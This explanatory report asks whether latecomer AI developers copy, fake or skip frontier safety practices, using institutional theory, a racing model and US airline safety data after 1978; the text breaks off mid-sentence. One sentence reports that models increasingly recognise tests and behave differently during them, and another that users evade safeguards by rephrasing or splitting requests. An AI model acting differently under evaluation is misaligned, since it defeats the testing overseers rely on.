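# Do latecomer AI developers adopt or skip the safety practices of incumbents?

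## Who counts as a latecomer, and what adopting a safety practice means

A latecomer is a company or country that enters an industry after others, the incumbents, have set its safety practices. A safety practice is any regular procedure for finding, limiting or reporting serious harm, such as a test before release or an inspection by outsiders. New American airlines after 1978, Indian makers of generic drugs and states building their first nuclear plant have all been latecomers to hazardous industries. Each could adopt the incumbents' safety practices, adopt them only on paper, or skip them to save money and time.

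The incumbents in AI are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which developed many of the procedures the industry uses to look for severe harm from frontier models, the models at or near the highest general capability of their time. The latecomers are the other American companies, several Chinese ones and a few elsewhere that have built models with similar capabilities since about 2023. A model that can help with a cyberattack is dangerous no matter who trained it, so the safety of AI depends partly on what the latecomers do.

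### Late by date and late by capability

Twelve companies were at or near the frontier in December 2026. Nine are the companies that a panel of experts grades on safety practices twice a year for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Amazon, Moonshot and Xiaomi also count because their models compete with those of the nine.

| Developer | Country | Founded, or began frontier work | Position |
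|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | UK and US | DeepMind 2010; merged with Google Brain 2023 | Incumbent |
| OpenAI | US | 2015 | Incumbent |
| Anthropic | US | 2021 | Incumbent |
| Meta | US | Research lab 2013; new frontier lab 2025 | Latecomer |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | US | 2023 | Latecomer |
| Amazon | US | First Nova models 2024 | Latecomer |
| Mistral | France | 2023 | Latecomer |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | 2019 | Latecomer |
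| Alibaba | China | First Qwen models 2023 | Latecomer |
| DeepSeek | China | 2023 | Latecomer |
| Moonshot | China | 2023 | Latecomer |
| Xiaomi | China | First MiMo models 2025 | Latecomer |

Whether a company counts as a latecomer depends on more than its founding date. Anthropic counts as an incumbent because its practices became part of the standard. In September 2023 it published the first safety framework, a kind of policy that other developers then copied. By founding date alone, it would be a late entrant, since former OpenAI employees founded it six years after OpenAI began and two years after Z.ai did.

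Meta is the reverse case, because its AI research lab is two years older than OpenAI but its frontier effort is younger than DeepSeek's. According to Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026), Meta's Llama 4 models met a lukewarm reception in April 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg was ready to rebuild the team from scratch. He put Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The unit's first model came out on 8 April 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*), and the first that the company calls frontier-class followed on 12 October (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026).

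The other way to define a latecomer is by how far its models trail. The best measurements concern open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and alter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

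A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi's gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The gap has not shrunk steadily either. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Raschka adds that the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real gap is longer.

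The estimated lag varies with the measure used. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general capability index. Its estimate for skill at cyberattacks is longer, at six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reports a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, on purpose or by accident,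 so the private figure is probably fairer.

Moonshot was hardly a latecomer by at least one popular measure. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at launch on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 53, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked higher, with 58. Kimi also ranked above Meta's Muse Wonder (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), although Meta's AI lab is ten years older than Moonshot, which was founded in 2023.

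Both definitions are useful. When a developer began its present frontier effort determines how many safety practices it could copy, and its capability lag gives some idea of how much pressure it is under to catch up. Where the two definitions conflict, the start date is the better guide to who is a latecomer, and it puts Meta and Moonshot in the same group. Z.ai fits less well because it was building large models before any safety framework existed and is late mainly in capability.

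In AI, even a company's starting date doesn't clearly show whether it is a latecomer. xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot all started in 2023, the year of the first safety framework, while the incumbents were still writing their safety rules. An airline that began flying in 1980, by contrast, faced rules that were decades old.

### The practices there are to copy

The broadest practice is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does if they appear. In most frameworks, the developer makes conditional promises. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a developer that adds security, restricts access and monitors use in real time if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use biological or nuclear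 weapons. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release if a model has a "High" capability, and during development if it has a "Critical" one.

Twenty companies have promised to publish such a policy, sixteen of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates models. All twelve commit to some safeguards on deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight name conditions under which they would stop developing a model.

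Dangerous-capability evaluations check whether a model has crossed a threshold by testing whether it could give serious help with, for example, a biological or cyber attack. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it ran trials of how much access to the model helped novices with biological work. To test hacking, AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines and counts how many steps of an attack a model completes unaided. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Developers also use red-teaming, in which people play the attacker and adapt their methods to the model they are testing.

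A bad result from these tests is more informative than a good one, because testers who are short of time or access miss problems. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently during them.

Developers publish the results in a system card, also called a model card, which they release with the model. The card describes how the company trained and tested the model and lists the model's known limits. It is often the main evidence outsiders have of what the company did before release.

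Outside testing means someone other than the developer runs the evaluations. AISI does this in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does it for the US government. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, though well below those of the best closed American models. Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, so this assessment doesn't show that Z.ai has adopted outside testing. A developer adopts the practice when it gives testers access they could not otherwise get, early enough for their findings to change the release.

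Safeguards against misuse apply once people are using the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for signs of abuse, and ban offenders. Users still get around individual safeguards by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, so developers combine several.

Securing model weights helps prevent theft. Anyone who copies the weights has the whole model and can remove its safeguards, so frameworks generally require models with more dangerous capabilities to be protected against more skilled thieves. Incident reporting is the systematic recording and sharing of cases in which the development or use of AI has caused harm. California and the European Union have begun to write parts of incident reporting and several other practices into law.

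### Four outcomes and three levels of evidence

A latecomer can adopt any of these practices, adopt it only on paper, skip it, or exceed what the incumbents do. With testing for dangerous capabilities, for example, a latecomer adopts the practice if it tests each new frontier model and acts on the results. It adopts the practice only on paper if it publishes a promise to test but then releases models without testing them, or despite what the tests found. It skips the practice if it neither promises nor tests. It exceeds the incumbents if it goes further than they do, such as by holding back every model until outside testers have finished. One company may well do all four, with different practices.

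A company may also test its models carefully and publish nothing, which from outside looks the same as skipping the tests. Whether an observer can tell the difference depends on how they measure adoption, which could be by what a company writes, what it does, or how much harm results.

Aviation has good data on harm because governments investigate airline accidents and publish the findings, and traffic statistics give the number of flights. Researchers can therefore compare the accident rates of new and old airlines without relying on what the airlines write in their manuals. For AI, most of the available data is on what companies write.

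Even written commitments are often hard to check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. The *AI Safety Index* looks at more than frameworks, but its seven reviewers still rely largely on public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute behind the index also surveys the companies. All three incumbents responded, but four latecomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, did not. The evidence is therefore weakest for latecomers, and a low grade for one of these four may partly reflect missing survey answers.

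Much less is known about what companies actually do. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have rarely assessed whether developers comply with their own frameworks, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standard audit exists. They also cite a study which found that companies had kept some earlier voluntary commitments much better than others. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports a harsher verdict on eight companies from an earlier edition of the index. By that verdict, the companies had adopted safety practices on paper without fully following them, although the graders relied heavily on company disclosures and could find only the gaps those disclosures revealed.

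Data on harm are weaker still. Reports of AI incidents are rising, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but so is the use of AI, and nobody has a measure of total use from which to calculate an incident rate. There are no standardised data for tracking progress on fairness and privacy over time. Safety frameworks aim to prevent the worst harms, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, which should never happen even once. If no such event has occurred, the developer may have been careful or just lucky.

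Even better data would not fully isolate the effect of entering late, because latecomers also differ from incumbents in other ways. Five of the nine latecomers in the table are Chinese and are subject to different laws. The latecomers also vary widely in size and funding. Meta expected capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to Witman, whereas Moonshot is a start-up. If Moonshot skips a practice that Meta adopts, its budget or its country might explain the difference.

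How much a developer discloses also varies with its customers. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers on disclosure, found that companies selling to other businesses were considerably more open in 2025. Four such companies averaged about five times as many points as the nine others for disclosing model inputs, such as training data.

The release of weights complicates the comparison most, because it changes which practices are possible. A developer that publishes weights permanently gives up the ability to monitor every user, ban abusers or withdraw the model, as AISI points out, and others can often undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. Moonshot therefore cannot protect Kimi K3.1 Pro in the way Anthropic protects Claude. One could call that skipping a practice, since Moonshot chose to release the weights, but the choice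 also has benefits, because users can run the model privately and safety researchers can study it from the inside. Comparing Kimi with Amazon's Ergo provides a partial check, since both are open-weight models from latecomers, but their developers differ in country and financial resources.

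## Why a late entrant would copy, fake or skip a safety practice

Latecomers usually also differ from incumbents in country, size and funding, but lateness alone changes a company's incentives in three ways. A latecomer can copy procedures that others paid to develop, which makes safety cheaper. Because it is behind, it can less easily spare money or time for safety. And customers and governments already have an idea of what a safe company looks like, so a latecomer can benefit from looking safe whether or not it is.

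### What a latecomer gains by copying

The classic argument that lateness can be an advantage comes from economic history. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) argued that late-industrialising countries do not simply retrace the path of the early ones. According to Fishlow's (2003) summary of the theory in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, latecomers relied more on borrowed, advanced technology and found substitutes for what they lacked and the pioneers had. Large banks supplied the capital for industry in Germany, while the state played a larger and more direct role in Russia, which was further behind.

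The same reasoning applies to safety. Incumbents often learn which procedures they need through accidents and failed attempts, and a latecomer can start with those procedures. A new AI developer can read the incumbents' safety frameworks and system cards for free and hire people who have run their safety tests.

Gerschenkron was explaining industrial growth, though, and his argument applies only partly to safety. A company can buy a modern machine without acquiring the habits needed to run it safely. Fishlow also points out that Gerschenkron said too little about countries that failed to develop, and about the domestic interests that compete to control an interventionist state. The second omission matters for safety because a state may have to inspect the same company it finances as a national champion (a company it favours so that the country has its own supplier).

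Firms also copy each other for reasons that have little to do with cost. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), by the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell, describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field so alike. Coercive pressure comes from anyone with power over the organisation, usually the state. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who don't know what works imitate organisations that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same ideas of proper practice and take them from one employer to the next.

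According to *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024), Powell and DiMaggio saw all of these at WNET, a New York public television station. The station depended on government money that the Reagan administration had cut, so it had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants advised it to replace its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, partly so it would seem modern. The station ended up looking like any other broadcaster.

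Customers and foreign governments can coerce a latecomer, as its own government can. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a review of four decades of research, counts a customer's demand that its suppliers hold a quality certificate as coercive pressure. The political scientist David Vogel made a similar argument about trade in 1995. Exporters selling in a large, strict market must meet its standards, and once they have paid to do so, they have less reason to resist the same standards at home. A demand of this kind is a market-access condition, a safety requirement that a firm must meet before it may sell or operate in a market. For example, American inspectors visit Indian factories that make drugs for the United States.

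The evidence for these pressures is uneven. Boxenbaum and Jonsson found that few researchers had tested whether organisations grow more alike, and that the answer depends on what they measure. One team found that British public bodies largely complied with the pressures on them but converged much less on a common practice. Another found that American colleges' programmes became more varied as the field matured. There is some direct evidence for coercive pressure. Employment equity laws changed organisations' structures and later their practices, even though the organisations had a good deal of influence over what counted as compliance.

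Imitation can also make safety worse. A latecomer that copies whatever successful firms do will copy their shortcuts as well as their precautions, so if the incumbents drop a practice, their imitators have less reason to keep it.

### What a latecomer gains by skipping

Skipping a safety practice saves money. It also saves time, which matters if being first matters. *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), models the second motive mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's progress is scored as *c* − *s*, so each unit of safety reduces progress by one unit. The team with the highest score wins.

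The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The result depends on what the teams know about each other.

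Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected gain, ε*se*/μ, equals the expected loss, ε/*n*, when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%.

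If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams (*n* = 2) and full enmity (*e* = 1), each team's safety level is half its capability, so a team at 0.8 chooses 0.4 and a team at 0.4 chooses 0.2. The weaker team still loses, because its score (capability minus safety) is 0.2 and its rival's is 0.4. The most capable team always wins in this version, so the weaker team's lack of precautions never causes a disaster.

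When every team knows the others' capabilities, the danger depends on the gap Δ between the top two. To overtake the leader, the second team must choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's level is *s*, the second team can expect almost *s* − Δ from winning and *s*(1 − *e*) from losing. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. Above that level, the second team would gain by undercutting the leader. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.5 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.5 without being undercut, but one that is 0.1 ahead can maintain only 0.1. A latecomer that narrows the gap therefore makes the incumbent less safe, even if it never takes the lead.

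The race is more dangerous when teams know more. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is two in three in both versions where teams know something, and one in two where they know nothing. AI developers publish test scores with their releases, so their situation is closest to the version with full information, although they can still hide unreleased models.

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a larger μ, which means that skill matters more relative to corner-cutting. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. In that case, the winner of a bigger field is less likely to be a weak team that took few precautions.

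The model leaves out most of the reasons to copy. It has no regulators, no customers who might prefer a safer product and no way for a laggard to adopt a leader's precautions cheaply. It also has only one prize, whereas a new airline can stay in business without being the first or the largest, so if it skips maintenance, the reason is more likely to be a tight budget than a race. The model also assumes that losers do no damage, which is doubtful for AI because a system months behind the best can still help someone carry out a cyberattack. The model is therefore more useful for showing how a close follower puts pressure on a leader than for predicting how much harm the follower will do.

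### What a latecomer gains by adopting on paper

A company that needs to look safe but finds the practice expensive can publish the policy and carry on as before. This can work for a long time because, as Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained in *Institutionalized Organizations*, organisations gain trust, money and a better chance of survival by having the departments, policies and procedures that society expects, whether or not these improve the work. When the expected procedures get in the way of the work, many organisations keep them but let them have less effect on how the work is done, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

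Managers can keep up a practice just for show without lying. They set vague goals, leave the daily work to professionals and avoid collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan observed that hospitals tried to ignore information on cure rates and that schools played down measures of achievement. People inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone else is acting in good faith. An inspection could upset that assumption, so such organisations try to keep inspections few and ceremonial, and outsiders often prefer not to look too closely either.

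Researchers disagree about how deliberate this is. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations often acted in good faith, and that committed staff worked hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Boxenbaum and Jonsson are more critical, writing that organisations that decouple must avoid close inspection or be exposed as frauds. In either case, adoption on paper lasts only until someone examines the work itself.

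It should also be more common where outsiders can't easily judge the product. Meyer and Rowan contrasted carmaking, where a customer or government can inspect every car, with schooling, where results are much harder to assess. Protection against rare disasters is more like schooling, because a clean record may be due to luck.

Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization or Conformity?*, tested whether late adopters in particular care more about form. They used survey and archival data on total quality management programmes, which are sets of methods for reducing errors and improving performance, at more than 2,700 American hospitals. They compared each programme's content with its adoption date and with measures of the hospital's efficiency and legitimacy, meaning its acceptance by outsiders.

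*Customization or conformity* predicted that hospitals adopting later would stick more closely to the standard programme, and that closer conformity would bring more legitimacy but less efficiency, according to a reader's summary on AcaWiki. It also predicted that having more partners with programmes would make late adopters conform more and early adopters conform less, perhaps because the early adopters learned from each other how to adapt the methods.

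The results broadly supported them. Early adopters tailored the methods to their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters gained legitimacy by adopting the standard form.

The study shows that outsiders reward late adopters for having the expected programme. If that reward doesn't depend on results, some latecomers will do the minimum needed to get it. But the study doesn't show that the late hospitals were faking. A hospital can carry out a standard programme faithfully, and in safety a standard programme may well be the better choice. A new airline, for example, is probably safer following an established maintenance manual than inventing its own.

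### A worked example

A calculation with invented figures shows how these incentives fit together. A latecomer is deciding whether to copy, fake or skip one safety practice, and it could lose a market worth 100 if regulators or customers catch it without the practice.

Adopting the practice fully costs 10 and, to keep the sum simple, removes the risks of losing the market and having an accident. Skipping it costs an average of 20.5, with 20 from a 0.2 chance of being caught and 0.5 from accidents. Adopting it only on paper costs 2 for the documents and the staff who write them, plus an average of 5 from a 0.05 chance of being caught and the same 0.5 from accidents. The total is 7.5, so paper adoption is the cheapest choice.

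| Situation | Full adoption | Paper adoption | Skipping | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10 | 7.5 | 20.5 | Paper |
| Inspectors on site, so that paper adopters face a 0.15 chance of being caught | 10 | 17.5 | 20.5 | Full |
| Copying lowers the cost of full adoption to 7 | 7 | 7.5 | 20.5 | Full |
| No market to lose | 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Skipping |

On-site inspectors can make full adoption the cheapest choice because they see whether staff carry out the procedure. With the other figures unchanged, this happens once a paper adopter's chance of being caught exceeds 0.075. Help from incumbents or foreign experts can have the same effect by making the real practice cheaper.

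The company's best choice also depends on how much the market is worth. If it is worth less than about 13, the company should skip the practice. Between about 13 and 150, it should adopt the practice only on paper, and above 150 it should adopt it fully. The threat of losing a moderately valuable market may therefore lead the company to document the practice without following it, unless someone also checks the work.

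### What the sum leaves out

The company counts only its own losses. Suppose an accident would also do outsiders expected harm of 30. Paper adoption still costs the company 7.5, so it looks like the best choice, although it saves the company 2.5 and leaves outsiders to bear the 30. Liability law can make the company count some of that harm, but a start-up that causes a catastrophe will go bankrupt long before it has paid for the damage.

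The calculation also assumes that the company knows the odds. A new entrant has had few accidents of its own, and may estimate its expected loss at 0.5 when the true figure is 5. With the true figure, paper adoption would cost 12 and full adoption would be cheaper, so choosing paper adoption would be a mistake even by the company's own selfish standard. Inexperience can also undermine full adoption. Staff who follow a borrowed procedure without understanding it may not notice when it doesn't fit their equipment, so a company can have a poor safety record without having decided to cut corners.

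Reputation is harder to quantify because companies share it. If one airline crashes or one laboratory's model helps with an attack, customers and governments may turn against the whole industry. The company that caused the accident bears only part of the loss, so it has too little reason to be careful. Because competitors bear the rest, incumbents have a selfish reason to teach latecomers their practices or to press governments to inspect them. Incumbents may also press for rules that are expensive mainly for newcomers, and it can be hard to tell the two motives apart.

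### Predictions for the later cases

If market access matters most, we would expect latecomers to adopt the practices that a valuable customer or foreign government requires and neglect the rest. The clearest test is a company or country that sells both at home and in a stricter market. For example, the United States restricts flights by foreign airlines if their country's aviation authority fails its safety assessment, so we would expect such a country to improve its safety oversight when its airlines want to fly there. If racing matters more, we would expect adoption to depend instead on how close competitors are, with both leaders and followers dropping precautions as the gap closes.

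How closely a company's daily work matches its written policies probably depends on how it is inspected. If inspectors only read policies, latecomers' policies will probably come to resemble the incumbents', while their accident records or test results remain worse. That difference is likely to shrink when inspectors watch the work, take samples or arrive unannounced, unless the company loses its market instead.

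Finally, latecomers are likely to be more careful about harm that people can see and trace to its source. A plane crash makes the news the same day, and everyone knows whose plane it was. A pill with too little of its active ingredient may harm patients for years without anyone suspecting the factory, so drug makers probably have more opportunity than airlines to adopt safety practices only on paper.

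## Inexperience and thin budgets: new American airlines after 1978

New American airlines are an unusually clean test of how being new affects an airline's safety. They flew in the same country and under the same safety law as the established airlines, so different national rules can't explain a difference in their safety records.

Until 1978, a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled airline fares and routes, and for decades it had approved no new trunk airlines, the big interstate carriers. The Airline Deregulation Act of that year let companies enter the industry, choose routes and set prices much more freely (Moses and Savage, *Transportation Deregulation and Safety*, 1988). The Act did not deregulate safety. McKenzie points out in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* (1991) that the Board closed but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to regulate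 safety.

New airlines entered under the old safety rules, but the FAA had fewer inspectors to enforce them. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) reports that the number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, found in 1987 that the FAA had cut its inspection force and prioritized certifying new airlines over inspecting existing ones.

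### Fatal crashes and lesser accidents

Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, compared new and old airlines by "death risk per flight", the chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight. They weighted each fatal accident by the share of passengers killed, added up the weights and divided by the number of flights. A crash that kills a quarter of the passengers counts as 0.25, whatever the size of the plane.

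In *Fear of Flying*, a review of the research, Rose (1991) reports that the death risk from 1979 to 1986 was about 1 in 11.8 million flights on established carriers and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new jet carriers. The risk on the new carriers was almost 14 times as high. Barnett and Higgins compared the new carriers with the established trunk airlines and found the risk twelve times as high, a statistically significant difference.

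The contrast between new and established carriers rests on three crashes. Sixteen of the 19 new carriers had no passenger deaths, and the other three had one fatal accident each. The new carriers' risk was high because they made so few flights. If the three crashes were equally deadly, one fewer would have lowered that risk to about 1 in 1.3 million, still nine times the established carriers' risk. It is therefore fairly certain that the new carriers were riskier, but three crashes are too few to show reliably by how much.

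Kanafani and Keeler (1989) reached a more reassuring conclusion. According to Savage, they compared 20 established carriers with 25 new ones from 1982 to 1985 on accidents, near mid-air collisions, FAA inspection results and maintenance spending, and could not show that the new carriers were less safe. The new carriers had a higher average accident rate, but rates varied so much between airlines that the difference could have been chance. They also found weak evidence that the new carriers spent relatively more on maintenance and had fewer near mid-air collisions.

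The two studies' results differ mainly because Barnett and Higgins counted deaths, while Kanafani and Keeler counted all accidents. Oster and Zorn (1987), in *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, calculated several measures for the same airlines from 1979 to 1985. Their "other jet carriers" include new companies and the charter and single-state airlines that deregulation allowed into scheduled interstate service. Local service airlines were established carriers that linked smaller communities.

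| Measure | Trunk airlines | Local service airlines | Other jet carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents per million departures | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Serious-injury accidents per million departures | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Minor accidents per million departures | 1.30 | 1.53 | 1.51 |
| Passenger deaths per million boardings | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

The other jet carriers had about four times as many fatal accidents per departure, but similar rates of lesser ones. Lesser accidents are more common, so they make up most of any total. Many also have little to do with how well an airline is run. Oster and Zorn found that a surprising number of serious injuries came from passengers ignoring the seatbelt sign in turbulence. The choice of fatality measure matters too, since the trunk airlines had almost as many passenger deaths per million boardings as the other jet carriers.

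The definition of a new airline also varied. Kanafani and Keeler classed Braniff and Continental as new because both had emerged from bankruptcy, although they adjusted for each separately. They counted Southwest as new and Pacific Southwest as established, although both had previously flown within a single state. Evans found that new airlines had less than half the accident rate of established ones, other things equal, and suggested that regulators may have watched the new ones more closely. Oster (2012), looking back after three decades, judged that the effect of new airlines was hard to assess because of the small numbers, but that it was not large.

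### The first five years

Later data allow a comparison that relies less on crashes. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) covers 79 airlines that were in their first five years at some point between 1990 and 1994. All had met the same market-access condition, because the FAA checks a new airline's manuals, aircraft, facilities and staff before letting it fly.

The auditors counted accidents, which kill or seriously injure someone or badly damage the aircraft, and incidents, which are less severe, such as engine malfunctions. They also counted the enforcement actions the FAA began, which range from warning letters to withdrawing an airline's right to fly. "Large" airlines flew aircraft with more than 30 seats or a comparable payload, and commuter airlines generally flew smaller ones. The rates are per 100,000 departures.

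| Airlines | Accidents | Incidents | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New large | 1.35 | 11.5 | 64.3 |
| Established large | 0.30 | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| New commuter | 0.48 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Established commuter | 0.46 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| All new | 0.60 | 8.1 | 14.8 |
| All established | 0.36 | 5.4 | 7.3 |

New large airlines had a much higher accident rate than established ones, while new and established commuter airlines had similar rates. The numbers are small here too. The full data in Flight Safety Foundation's *Report Says Lapses in Oversight of New Airlines Illustrate "Long-standing Problems"* (1997) include only four accidents at new large airlines, in about 296,000 departures. They would have had about one at the rate of established large airlines.

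Incidents and enforcement actions are more numerous but less reliable as measures of safety, because airlines may fail to report incidents and some FAA offices were quicker than others to take action. More than half of the new airlines had no incidents, and ten of the 29 new large airlines accounted for three-quarters of that group's enforcement actions. The auditors warned against concluding that new airlines in general were unsafe.

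The FAA's national guidelines did not call for extra inspections of new airlines, but its field offices inspected new large airlines about three times as often as established ones, once every 20 departures compared with once every 66. The extra inspections explain only part of the gap in enforcement, because new large airlines also faced about two and a half times as many enforcement actions per inspection.

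The extra attention often went to airlines that needed it less. GAO found no clear relationship between how often the FAA inspected an airline and how many problems the airline had. Among the 17 new large airlines responsible for most of the trouble, inspections ranged from one for every two departures to one for every 66. New commuter airlines also had an above-average incident rate, but the FAA inspected them no more often than established ones.

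New commuter airlines had about the same incident rate as established ones in their first year and twice that rate in their third, after which it fell. The rate for new large airlines more than tripled between the first year and the second. Inexperience alone doesn't explain this pattern, because the first year should then have been the worst. FAA officials thought that fleets might have grown faster than the airlines could train staff and maintain aircraft. A company that can run a small fleet safely may therefore still not know how to run a much larger one.

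### Money or experience

A young airline often has little money and little experience, so it is hard to tell whether it is skipping precautions to save money or doesn't yet know how to carry them out. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tried to separate the effects of money and experience with data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Her model predicts an airline's accident rate from its previous year's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs), its experience (the total distance it had flown since it began), and conditions such as average flight length and the share of foreign flights. The model includes both profit and experience, so it estimates the effect of each with the other held constant.

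A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, but it became larger and statistically stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. That makes it less likely that the link exists only because good managers make airlines both profitable and safe.

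The effect seems to come from small and medium-sized airlines. Rose found no clear relationship between profit and accidents at the largest airlines, although the accident data were too sparse to prove that size mattered. The difference was clearer in the incident data, which cover 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. Each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, while at large airlines higher profits were associated with more reports. Profit may matter less to safety at large airlines because they can borrow more easily in a bad year, or because the FAA watches them more closely. Rose had to leave out commuter airlines, so even her "small" airlines were large by industry standards.

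Savage doubts that the accident result is good evidence about deregulated airlines, because three-quarters of the data come from before 1978. Profitable airlines may have been safer in the 1960s and 1970s because they could buy the new, safer jets sooner. He finds the incident data more persuasive.

Experience had a separate effect. It made no clear difference to total accidents, but airlines that had flown more miles had fewer fatal accidents and fewer incidents. An extra 2.5 billion miles was associated with 63% fewer incident reports. This fits the comparisons of new and old airlines, in which the new ones had a worse record on fatal accidents but not on accidents as a whole.

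Other evidence also points towards inexperience. In a later analysis by Oster and Zorn, which Rose cites, new carriers had 0.60 pilot-error accidents per million departures, compared with 0.16 for trunk airlines. If Kanafani and Keeler are right about maintenance spending, the average new airline was not neglecting its planes to save money. A profit margin five percentage points higher was associated with a little over 15% fewer fatal accidents, which is too small an effect to explain a twelvefold gap in death risk.

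Inexperience therefore looks like the larger cause, with tight budgets making it worse. The two overlap, however, because veteran pilots and longer training cost money, and an airline that keeps wages down by hiring novices ends up with less experienced crews.

### ValuJet 592

ValuJet began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and had 47 about two years later. It paid other companies to do its heavy maintenance. One of them, SabreTech, removed chemical oxygen generators from aircraft it was servicing. These canisters supply passengers' oxygen masks in an emergency and become very hot when activated.

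The generators had not been used up, so they needed safety caps, which SabreTech's maintenance crews did not fit. A stock clerk who didn't understand the danger then labelled the generators "empty", according to AVweb's *Close-Up*. On 11 May 1996 they went into the forward cargo hold of ValuJet Flight 592 at Miami. At least one went off and started a fire. The plane crashed in the Everglades about ten minutes after take-off, killing all 110 people on board.

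The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, blamed both companies and the regulator. NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997) lists three probable causes:

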